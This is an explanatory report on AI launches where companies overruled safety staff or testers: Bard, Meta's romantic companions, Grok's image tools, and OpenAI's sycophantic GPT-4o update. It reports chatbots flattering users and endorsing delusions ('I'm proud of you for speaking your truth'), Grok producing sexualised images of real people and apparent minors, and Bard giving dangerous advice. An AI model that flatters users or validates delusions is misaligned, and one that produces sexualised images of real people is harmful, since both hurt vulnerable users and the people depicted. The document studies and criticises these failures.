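Under the fallback plan, a bad test result could have changed which model OpenAI released, but OpenAI could still have kept its launch date. The plan was a safeguard only if OpenAI had tested the earlier version properly and the testers could recognise a bad result in time.

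The deployment in India bypassed a review, whereas the GPT-4o review had to fit a fixed launch date. A bypassed review produces no warning, and the people in charge may mistake the lack of findings for good news. When the launch date is fixed, testers may find a problem but report it too late. Suppose a test takes five days of a seven-day schedule and gives a worrying result that takes another five days to check. The testers will have their answer three days after the launch. Until then, executives have only an unconfirmed result to weigh against a date they have already chosen.

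OpenAI may have fitted its safety review of GPT-4o to a launch date. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had been given nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. The first results, which came from incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to release. People familiar with the project told the paper that a later analysis, made after the public had begun using GPT-4o, found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, its ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour.

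OpenAI's published assessment conflicts with that account. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "medium", the highest level at which its rules then allowed a release. The Journal's sources may have been describing a provisional result or a different standard. Even a "medium" rating, though, was high enough to make a careful second check worthwhile before the launch.

The schedule has since become an issue in court. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, alleging that the company rushed GPT-4o to market without proper testing and that the chatbot encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). The suit also alleges a failure to intervene over 18 months. These allegations are unproven. The hurried tests covered weapons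 and cyberattacks, which are a different kind of danger, so a second or third week of the same tests would probably not have revealed this one.

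## Staff and safety reviewers overruled by executives: Bard, Meta's AI companions and Grok

In March 2023, Google's safety reviewers concluded that the company's chatbot, Bard, was not ready because it could cause harm. Google released it shortly afterwards. Staff at Meta objected just as plainly to AI companions that could take part in sexual or romantic conversations. At X, Elon Musk's social network, safety teams warned that AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children and celebrities. These objections were more specific than a tester's feeling that something was wrong, and people with authority heard them at all three companies. It is less clear who overruled the staff, especially at X.

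### Bard's staff trial and risk evaluation

Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy", according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers. One employee wrote that Bard, when asked how to land a plane, regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said that its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

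In February an employee had written in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Nobody has said whether they included the people who would decide on the launch.

Members of Google's responsible innovation group, whose job was to uphold the company's AI principles, submitted the risk evaluation to Jen Gennai, who led AI governance. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled it.

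Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She did not say whether those leaders also saw the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready. Every new product has a list of risks, so leaders who saw only the list could have approved the launch without having to reject a recommendation to wait.

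An unnamed former high-level employee later gave a harsher account in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. The former employee alleged that the reviewers had called the model unsafe and advised Google not to turn it on, and that Gennai edited their responses before pushing the product up to leadership. In both accounts, Gennai changed the reviewers' work and passed the matter up, but the accounts differ on whether her changes strengthened or weakened the warning.

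Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, the cloud business and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Ethics staff also said they had been told not to obstruct the new generative AI tools or try to have them cancelled.

Google had relaxed its attitude to risk some months earlier. In December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, senior leaders declared a competitive emergency, or "code red". Gennai told her group that month that compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored its products for readiness in several categories, and child safety still required 100 per cent. But for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for a launch. In effect, she was proposing to lower a launch requirement in advance, which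 would let through the same product as ignoring a failed test.

Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. Some employees also thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots, though it was the reviewers' job to assess the risk.

### Why Google called Bard an experiment

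According to employees, Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive a new product's shortcomings as long as the company called it an "experiment". The label prepares users for mistakes they would not expect from a finished search engine. Bard also displayed a warning that it might give inaccurate information, and 9to5Google credited Google for this because competing products had no such warning.

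The label seems to have changed the question inside Google as well. The reviewers had asked whether Bard was ready, but by Gennai's account the senior leaders asked whether a limited experimental launch was appropriate. That test was easier to pass, because the leaders could accept everything in the risk evaluation and still approve the release.

However, calling Bard an experiment did not improve its answers. A disclaimer helps when users can check a statement, such as the date of a film's release. A novice diver who asks how quickly to surface usually doesn't know the answer, and can't tell from a general notice about inaccuracy which sentence is wrong. Experiments also usually end if they produce certain results. Gennai mentioned safeguards and disclaimers, but not how many dangerous answers would make Google withdraw Bard.

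Some people at Google had a better argument for launching early, which was that new technology improves faster with public feedback. Ordinary users can find faults that testers miss, as Sydney's long, hostile conversations show. But Google did not need the public to discover Bard's bad advice on diving, because its employees had already found it.

Nobody appears to have documented an injury caused by Bard's advice on flying or diving, the subject of the most frightening warnings. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, files Bloomberg's report under a factual error Bard made in a promotional video. That error showed the public that Bard got facts wrong, as employees had complained.

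The lack of a known injury is only weak evidence that the advice was harmless. Few people need a chatbot to tell them how to land a plane, and an injured diver might never mention where the advice came from. Google may also have fixed those answers before the launch, since Gennai referred to stronger safeguards. The lack of a known injury is equally consistent with the reviewers' warning that Bard could cause harm and the leaders' view that the risk was small enough to accept.

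### Minors and romantic chatbots at Meta

Meta released its AI companions, chatbots designed to keep users company, in early 2024. Most of what is known about the staff's objections comes from emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained for a lawsuit against the company. They became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the main ones. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The messages only partly support this allegation.

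Two of Meta's safety leaders objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters under the age of 18. Ravi Sinha, the company's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, its global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

Mark Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with the safety staff on this point. In February an employee reported that Zuckerberg believed adults should not be able to use "U18 AIs for romance purposes" (U18 is Meta's shorthand for people under 18). Yet in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots. If the employee described Zuckerberg's view correctly, he had decided in the safety staff's favour and Meta failed to carry out the decision.

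The staff had less success in limiting what teenage users could do. According to the same message, Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers. This left open whether older teenagers could have them, and how romantic a conversation could become before it counted as explicit. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and emphasise "general principles of choice and non-censorship". He also wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about sex. By March, employees were discussing "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

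Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the company's approach was unwise. He feared that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. In an email he asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and added that a public backlash was inevitable.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's official guidelines had allowed its chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said the approval had been an error and that it was changing its policies. The messages from March 2024 make that explanation harder to believe, since they suggest Meta was deliberately building romantic chatbots for minors. But a plan for 17-year-olds would not by itself explain a rule about "a child", so part of the guidelines may still have been a mistake.

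The clearest refusal described in the messages concerned parental controls. An employee wrote in March 2024 that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, "stating Mark decision". The evidence for Zuckerberg's role is third-hand, because the employee was repeating what those leaders said he had decided, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing.

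Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". Lawyers select evidence that helps their case, and other messages may change how these should be understood. Stone also argued that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg saying that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic ones. Stone's quoted replies did not address parental controls. Engadget's headline, *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, is therefore closer to the evidence than a general claim that he blocked curbs. In January 2026, shortly before the documents became public, Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had a new version.

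### What the New Mexico court decided

The lawsuit has since produced a jury verdict and a judge's ruling, but neither settled who overruled Meta's safety staff. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million. This part of the case dealt with risks on Meta's platforms and whether the company had described them honestly. Torrez said after the verdict that executives had "disregarded warnings from their own employees", according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). The jury did not have to decide whether this was true of the chatbots.

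Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the rest of the case on 6 August, after a trial without a jury. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found that harm on Meta's platforms extended to users' sexualised interactions with the chatbots. He cited expert testimony on how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots.

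Biedscheid also wrote that such harmful use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Meta had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed, even though it spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers got around its safety tools. He based his conclusion on what any company should know about its users and did not need the staff's messages to reach it. His paragraphs on chatbots do not mention Zuckerberg or the refusal of parental controls, so the claims about them remain allegations.

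The judge ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor, which is close to what Sinha and Davis had wanted two and a half years earlier. Torrez counted the limits on chatbots among the most important parts of the ruling, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

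Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, pointed out that the order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the safeguards. Hay, Knauth and Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, reported that Meta planned to appeal and remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online".

### Grok's image tools

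Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. In December 2025 it merged Grok's image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account make AI pictures, including altered photographs of real people. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. Two people described these warnings to the Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The reporters did not publish or date the messages, so it is hard to tell how close to the December release they were sent.

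Other signs of the problem appeared well before December. A person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. In June, a post on X about such edits to photographs of real women received more than 27 million views. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025) reports that by September, current and former workers had told Business Insider that Grok had sometimes generated sexual abuse material involving children.

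xAI had also changed how it trained Grok. Its "AI tutors" label the chatbot's outputs to help improve later ones. At first the company told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that rule had changed, and one worker on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine.

Adding the tools to X increased the supply of images that its existing filters were least able to catch. Such filters typically find child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones. A newly edited photograph has no match there, so it doesn't automatically trigger an alert.

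The structure of X and xAI made it harder for warnings to reach the right person, and X's safety staff struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three members, while rivals such as OpenAI had dozens. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

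Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that xAI ignored internal warnings, but they did not name the person who approved the December release. Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, said he was "intimately involved" with the chatbot's programming and outputs. She was not a neutral witness, because she was in a custody dispute with him and users had used Grok to make sexualised images of her. None of this shows that Musk personally received the safety teams' warnings.

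The harm from Grok is much better documented than the harm from Bard. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have produced about 200 images a day that appeared to show children. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to St. Clair, Grok produced text acknowledging that she did not consent to the images and then made more explicit ones.

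xAI made no public statement for several days. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that an "apology" circulating at the time was text Grok had generated at a user's request. The apology is therefore not evidence of what the company thought. Neither xAI nor X answered the Washington Post's detailed questions.

Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that it refused illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" might occasionally produce something unexpected, which the company would fix immediately. His denial covered only naked images, a narrower category than the sexualised images in the estimate. His hacking explanation is also hard to reconcile with the worker's account, in which Grok usually complied when users simply asked.

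After the outcry, xAI restricted image generation to paying customers, and X said it would block revealing images of real people in places where such images were illegal. Users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app after that announcement. Some countries banned Grok, according to Landers, Cuevas and Craig. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

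### The reasons for going ahead

Competition mattered most clearly at Google, where ChatGPT had prompted the code red and Microsoft was launching Bing Chat. It also mattered at xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps. Judged by popularity, the release was a success. Grok entered the top ten during the scandal, and its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72 per cent higher than in the same period of December.

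Waiting is more harmful to a company when a competitor is ahead, and executives can reasonably consider that, but it is a better argument against a long delay than against a small restriction. After Google's photo service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas" in 2015, the company removed all results for that search term and two others instead of fixing the underlying technology. It could likewise have launched Bard in March but stopped it from answering questions about landing planes and diving. X could have added Grok's tools without letting users edit photographs of real people.

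Executives also overruled warnings because they were confident that problems could be fixed after release. Gennai referred to continued training after Bard's launch, and Musk promised immediate repairs to Grok. This approach is sensible for mistakes that do little damage before someone corrects them. If Bard gives one user the wrong date, a better version can give the next user the right one. But a sexualised photograph that has already spread across X is much harder to undo, and restricting Grok later doesn't help the person in it.

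Executives and safety staff also disagreed about what users should be free to do. Zuckerberg's reported preference for choice is reasonable when adults want to talk to a chatbot about sex, but it is a poor argument against parental controls, which would have given families another choice. His reasons for rejecting them do not appear in the published messages. Musk compared what Grok would allow in the United States with an R-rated film, but he was referring to nudity of "imaginary adult humans", while the safety teams at X had warned about nudity of real people.

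Musk also said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This holds users responsible after they make an image, but X's staff had been asking management to consider what the tools would let users make. It also overlooks the women whose pictures strangers edited with Grok. They could not choose whether to accept the risk, as Bard's users could after reading the notice about inaccurate answers.

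## Testers' doubts against good metrics: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, some expert testers at OpenAI said that an update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. Their objection was much vaguer than those of staff at Google, Meta and X, who objected to particular dangers, such as bad advice on diving or sexual images of real people. The people deciding on the launch gave more weight to good test results. OpenAI withdrew the update within five days of starting the release because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas.

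The main source on this decision is OpenAI's own post-mortem, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI was frank about the mistake but did not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts or what scores the update received.

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Each involved another round of post-training, the later stages of a model's training. Engineers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single model and reviewed that model for launch.

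Post-training starts with a base model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

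A reward signal is a score for some quality of a response. OpenAI considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. These qualities can conflict. For example, praising a bad business plan may please the user without helping them. The weight of each signal therefore affects what the model learns to do.

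For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described such ratings as a normal part of teaching its models, so what was new may have been how directly the training used them.

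The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

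To see how this can happen, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply to a bad business plan three points higher than a flattering one. Engineers separately test two additional signals, each of which favours the flattering reply by two points. The honest reply still leads by one point in each test, but when they combine the two signals, the flattering reply leads by one point. Reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many prompts and responses, so even a small lead can gradually change the model's behaviour.

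OpenAI published no figures of this kind, and its staff gave several other explanations at the time. Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes a post in which Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message with unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, is a set of instructions that the company adds before the user's first message.

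McLaughlin's explanation is compatible with the post-mortem, since both the training and the system prompt could have encouraged flattery. However, OpenAI mentioned the system prompt there only as a way to fix the problem, and didn't say whether the testers and A/B test users had the same prompt as the public. If theirs was different, they were judging a somewhat different product.

### What the review found

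The combined model went through OpenAI's usual review before launch. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. The small number of users in the A/B test also seemed to like it, although the test lacked the measures to reveal sycophancy.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used for deployment measured sycophancy either, even though the Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's account, includes a reaction from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the company's admission and hoped that it would now have tests for every goal in the Model Spec.

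Such tests already existed elsewhere. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law listed two test sets that anyone could download. In a typical test, the user asks the same question several times but expresses a different opinion each time. The model is being sycophantic if its factual answer changes to match the opinion.

OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. But a model can safely answer a question about medication and still congratulate a user who says they have stopped taking theirs. This may be one reason the update got through the review, though OpenAI did not publish the prompts it used.

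The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. Some had doubts about the update's tone and style, or felt that it was generally off. But according to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their hands-on testing, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

Other accounts often make the warning sound stronger. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) overstates the case in its headline, since the people deciding on the launch considered the testers' doubts before overruling them. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* says the internal experts "noticed and raised the alarm", which suggests they had identified the flattery. OpenAI's account supports only the claim that some testers were uneasy and could not, or did not, say that the model was too eager to please.

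Even so, the testers' unease was probably related to the later failure. Flattery affects a chatbot's tone, and a tester may notice the change before working out its cause. OpenAI concluded that the testers had been picking up on something its other measurements missed.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update despite positive results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and in the post-mortem it called this decision "the wrong call".

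There was a reasonable case for launching. ChatGPT is a product for the public, and the A/B test showed what its users preferred. Experienced testers have their own tastes, and they may dislike a new version because they are used to the old one. If their impressions always prevailed, a few employees could hold back changes that millions of people would welcome.

A vibe check is meant to catch problems that other tests miss, so good scores on those tests could not show that the testers were wrong. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

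OpenAI also presented the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update, although it could have delayed the launch while it investigated. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that a company should at least find out why a model feels wrong before releasing it, and may then launch it anyway. OpenAI's staff could have asked the testers for the conversations that troubled them, tried similar prompts on the old and new versions, and run a public test for sycophancy.

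A short delay would probably have done OpenAI little harm. The company had not announced the update in advance, so customers were not waiting for a particular date. A delay would, however, have kept the update's improvements from users for a few days.

It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not disclose how often testers had expressed similar doubts about earlier updates, or how those updates turned out after launch. The remark would have been very weak evidence of a problem if testers said that nearly every new version felt off, but it deserved much more attention if they seldom complained. John Pressman, an AI commentator quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought the post-mortem gave too little detail to show whether this had been a deployment blunder or something much more serious.

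### From 24 April to the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Altman announced on X that OpenAI had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". Users started complaining almost immediately about the model's excessive praise.

Some of their examples were ridiculous. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". It also praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". Others were more worrying. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the chatbot insisted that the user was a divine messenger.

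*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported the question about the cereal cafe, and Georgetown Law collected the other examples from public reports. Some users were deliberately testing how far the flattery would go, and people share strange answers more readily than ordinary ones. The examples therefore show that the update could produce such answers, but not how often it did. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, said he had begun receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as usual, but he called this purely anecdotal.

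OpenAI monitored feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night Altman acknowledged on X that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o too flattering and annoying, and engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. McLaughlin called this the "first fix" and said the model should already be slightly better.

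On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. In an explanation published on Tuesday, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

OpenAI later described the Sunday night repair as "immediate action". The company acted quickly once it had decided there was a problem, but users had been describing the problem since the release. A small group of users had tried the update before its release but had rated it favourably. The complaints that led to the rollback were written descriptions of what the chatbot had said, much closer in form to the testers' remarks than to the measurements OpenAI had given more weight.

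### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a fuller account in the New York Times, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o and chose a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in A/B tests of these, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

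HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. The team said HH felt off, according to one of its members. The reporters described HH as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees also told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Several details differ from OpenAI's account or add to it.

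| Matter | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had doubts | Some expert testers | The Model Behavior team, according to one member |
| Whether staff named sycophancy | Not explicitly in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk for a while | Three employees described a Slack channel about it, with no date given |
| What favoured the launch | Good evaluations, and users who seemed to like the model | Users preferred HH and returned to it more often |
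| What replaced the update | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering |

The Slack channel matters most for judging the warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mentioned it before describing the launch decision, but did not say when the team had created it. If staff set it up because of HH, they had identified the problem before the release, and OpenAI left something important out of its account. But the channel may have been part of the longer discussion about GPT-4o that OpenAI acknowledged. Staff might also have discussed sycophancy on Slack without listing it as a finding of their hands-on tests. In either case, both accounts could be true.

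The description of HH as too eager also needs care, because the employees gave it months after the rollback, when everyone knew what had been wrong with the update. People remember a vague worry as more precise once they have learned its cause. The post-mortem was written sooner after the event, but OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound weak. Until somebody publishes the testers' original comments, the safer conclusion is that they expressed unease and may or may not have identified flattery.

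The reporters' source also attributed the doubts to the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, while OpenAI referred only to "some" testers. A negative judgement by that team would deserve more weight than the impressions of a few individuals, but the attribution depends on a single member of the team.

In the employees' account of the A/B test, OpenAI had a stronger commercial reason to launch than in its post-mortem, where the company wrote only that users seemed to like the update. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and that people's return showed the product was useful.

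The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* went further than the investigation it summarised, saying that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot specifically to increase interaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported only that HH's engineers had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, and that the finished version did well on daily return. A company can choose the version that brings people back most often without having trained it to do so.

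OpenAI had some reason to doubt that a higher return rate was good news. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

The investigation also uncovered a warning that OpenAI had not mentioned in the post-mortem. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a surge of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to several senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar".

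These emails concerned earlier versions of GPT-4o, so they could not show that HH would be worse. But they were more specific than the testers' remarks, and they reached the chief executive about a month before the release. Someone who had read them might have asked whether the new version was more likely to encourage such beliefs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not report whether anyone connected the emails to HH when deciding on the launch.

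### The version that OpenAI restored

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it made GG the default again. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries the company did not want to lose those gains by going back further. But Altman had just said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too flattering, so OpenAI had decided to keep running a version with a milder form of the same fault.

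*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead names a version from November 2024 as the replacement. The Times account is more convincing because it is based on interviews with OpenAI staff and explains why the company chose GG. OpenAI's first two public explanations referred only to an earlier version.

Restoring the previous version was still better than leaving the April update in place, and an even older model would have had its own faults. But OpenAI's assurance that users again had a more balanced model could have led them to think the problem was solved.

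Adler had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to trick people into accepting insecure computer code. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he argued on 8 May that the company should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but that the missing test was only part of the problem. He asked what such tests would have shown before the launch, and whether the rollback had fixed ChatGPT. He also feared that preventing misbehaviour might be well beyond what companies could yet do.

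A score from the missing sycophancy tests would have helped only if it had been bad enough to worry the people deciding on the release. If GG already flattered users, comparing it with the update might have shown only a modest increase in sycophancy. OpenAI would then have needed a limit on how much sycophancy it would accept in any version, including the one already in use.

Early checks by journalists could not settle whether ChatGPT had improved. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked it whether she was a god. It replied that there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity, though it offered to explore the idea as a metaphor. The answer was sensible, but a single direct question does not show how the model would respond after weeks of personal conversation.

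Goldman (2025) reported on 1 May, in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that outside experts also doubted that a quick fix would work. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional beliefs.

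The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cover a much longer period than the few days when HH was available, so they do not show how much harm this update caused. They are better evidence that the behaviour was dangerous before and after the update.

### The lawsuits and the April decision

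Several people have sued OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o, but the dates of those conversations limit what the cases can show about the launch of HH. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes messages from March 2025 in which the chatbot allegedly told a man that he was a Christ-like figure and assured him that he was not deluded. He survived a suicide attempt at the end of that month, almost four weeks before OpenAI began releasing HH.

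If the messages are genuine, GPT-4o was already encouraging dangerous beliefs before the April changes to its training. Some of the messages date from mid-March, which is also before GG. This fits the strange emails that OpenAI's leaders were receiving that month. It doesn't show that anyone at the company had seen this man's conversations, and the allegations remain unproven.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, died on 11 April, also before the update. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of their amended complaint, the parents allege that OpenAI twice removed suicide prevention safeguards to increase engagement. This serious allegation concerns earlier decisions and is separate from why the company launched HH.

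Alice Carrier died in July 2025, after the rollback. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and argues that the company "knew exactly what it was doing". But OpenAI was explaining a mistake in hindsight, after withdrawing the update, so the admission does not establish what its leaders knew before the launch.

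The episode could matter more in judging what OpenAI did afterwards. From the end of April, the company could no longer say it was unaware of the danger, and it had restored a version that Altman considered too flattering. To connect these events with a death in July, a court would need to know which version the person was using and how OpenAI had changed it in the meantime.

Eight US states made broader claims when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. They alleged that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that led it to reinforce dangerous beliefs, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. No court had found the allegations to be true when the eight states sued.

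In July 2025 Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the April release and what OpenAI's internal messages showed about its knowledge of sycophancy. Neither the post-mortem nor the Times investigation names the person who approved the release. Lawyers who obtained the testers' notes and the Slack messages could check which were written before the launch, and whether anyone had told whoever approved the release that the model was flattering its users.

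## What an A/B test can and cannot show about harmful behaviour

OpenAI released the April 2025 update partly because users in an A/B test seemed to like it, but the company needed to know more than whether users liked it. What a test can show depends on which outcome a company measures, how common that outcome is and how long the test runs.

### How large a test has to be

An A/B test assigns users to two versions at random, so apart from the version they use, the groups differ only by chance, whether in age, mood, choice of topic or anything else. If users of the new version give more thumbs-up ratings than chance is likely to explain, the new version is probably the cause. Comparing this week's ratings with last week's is much less reliable, because a school holiday or a big news story can change what people ask.

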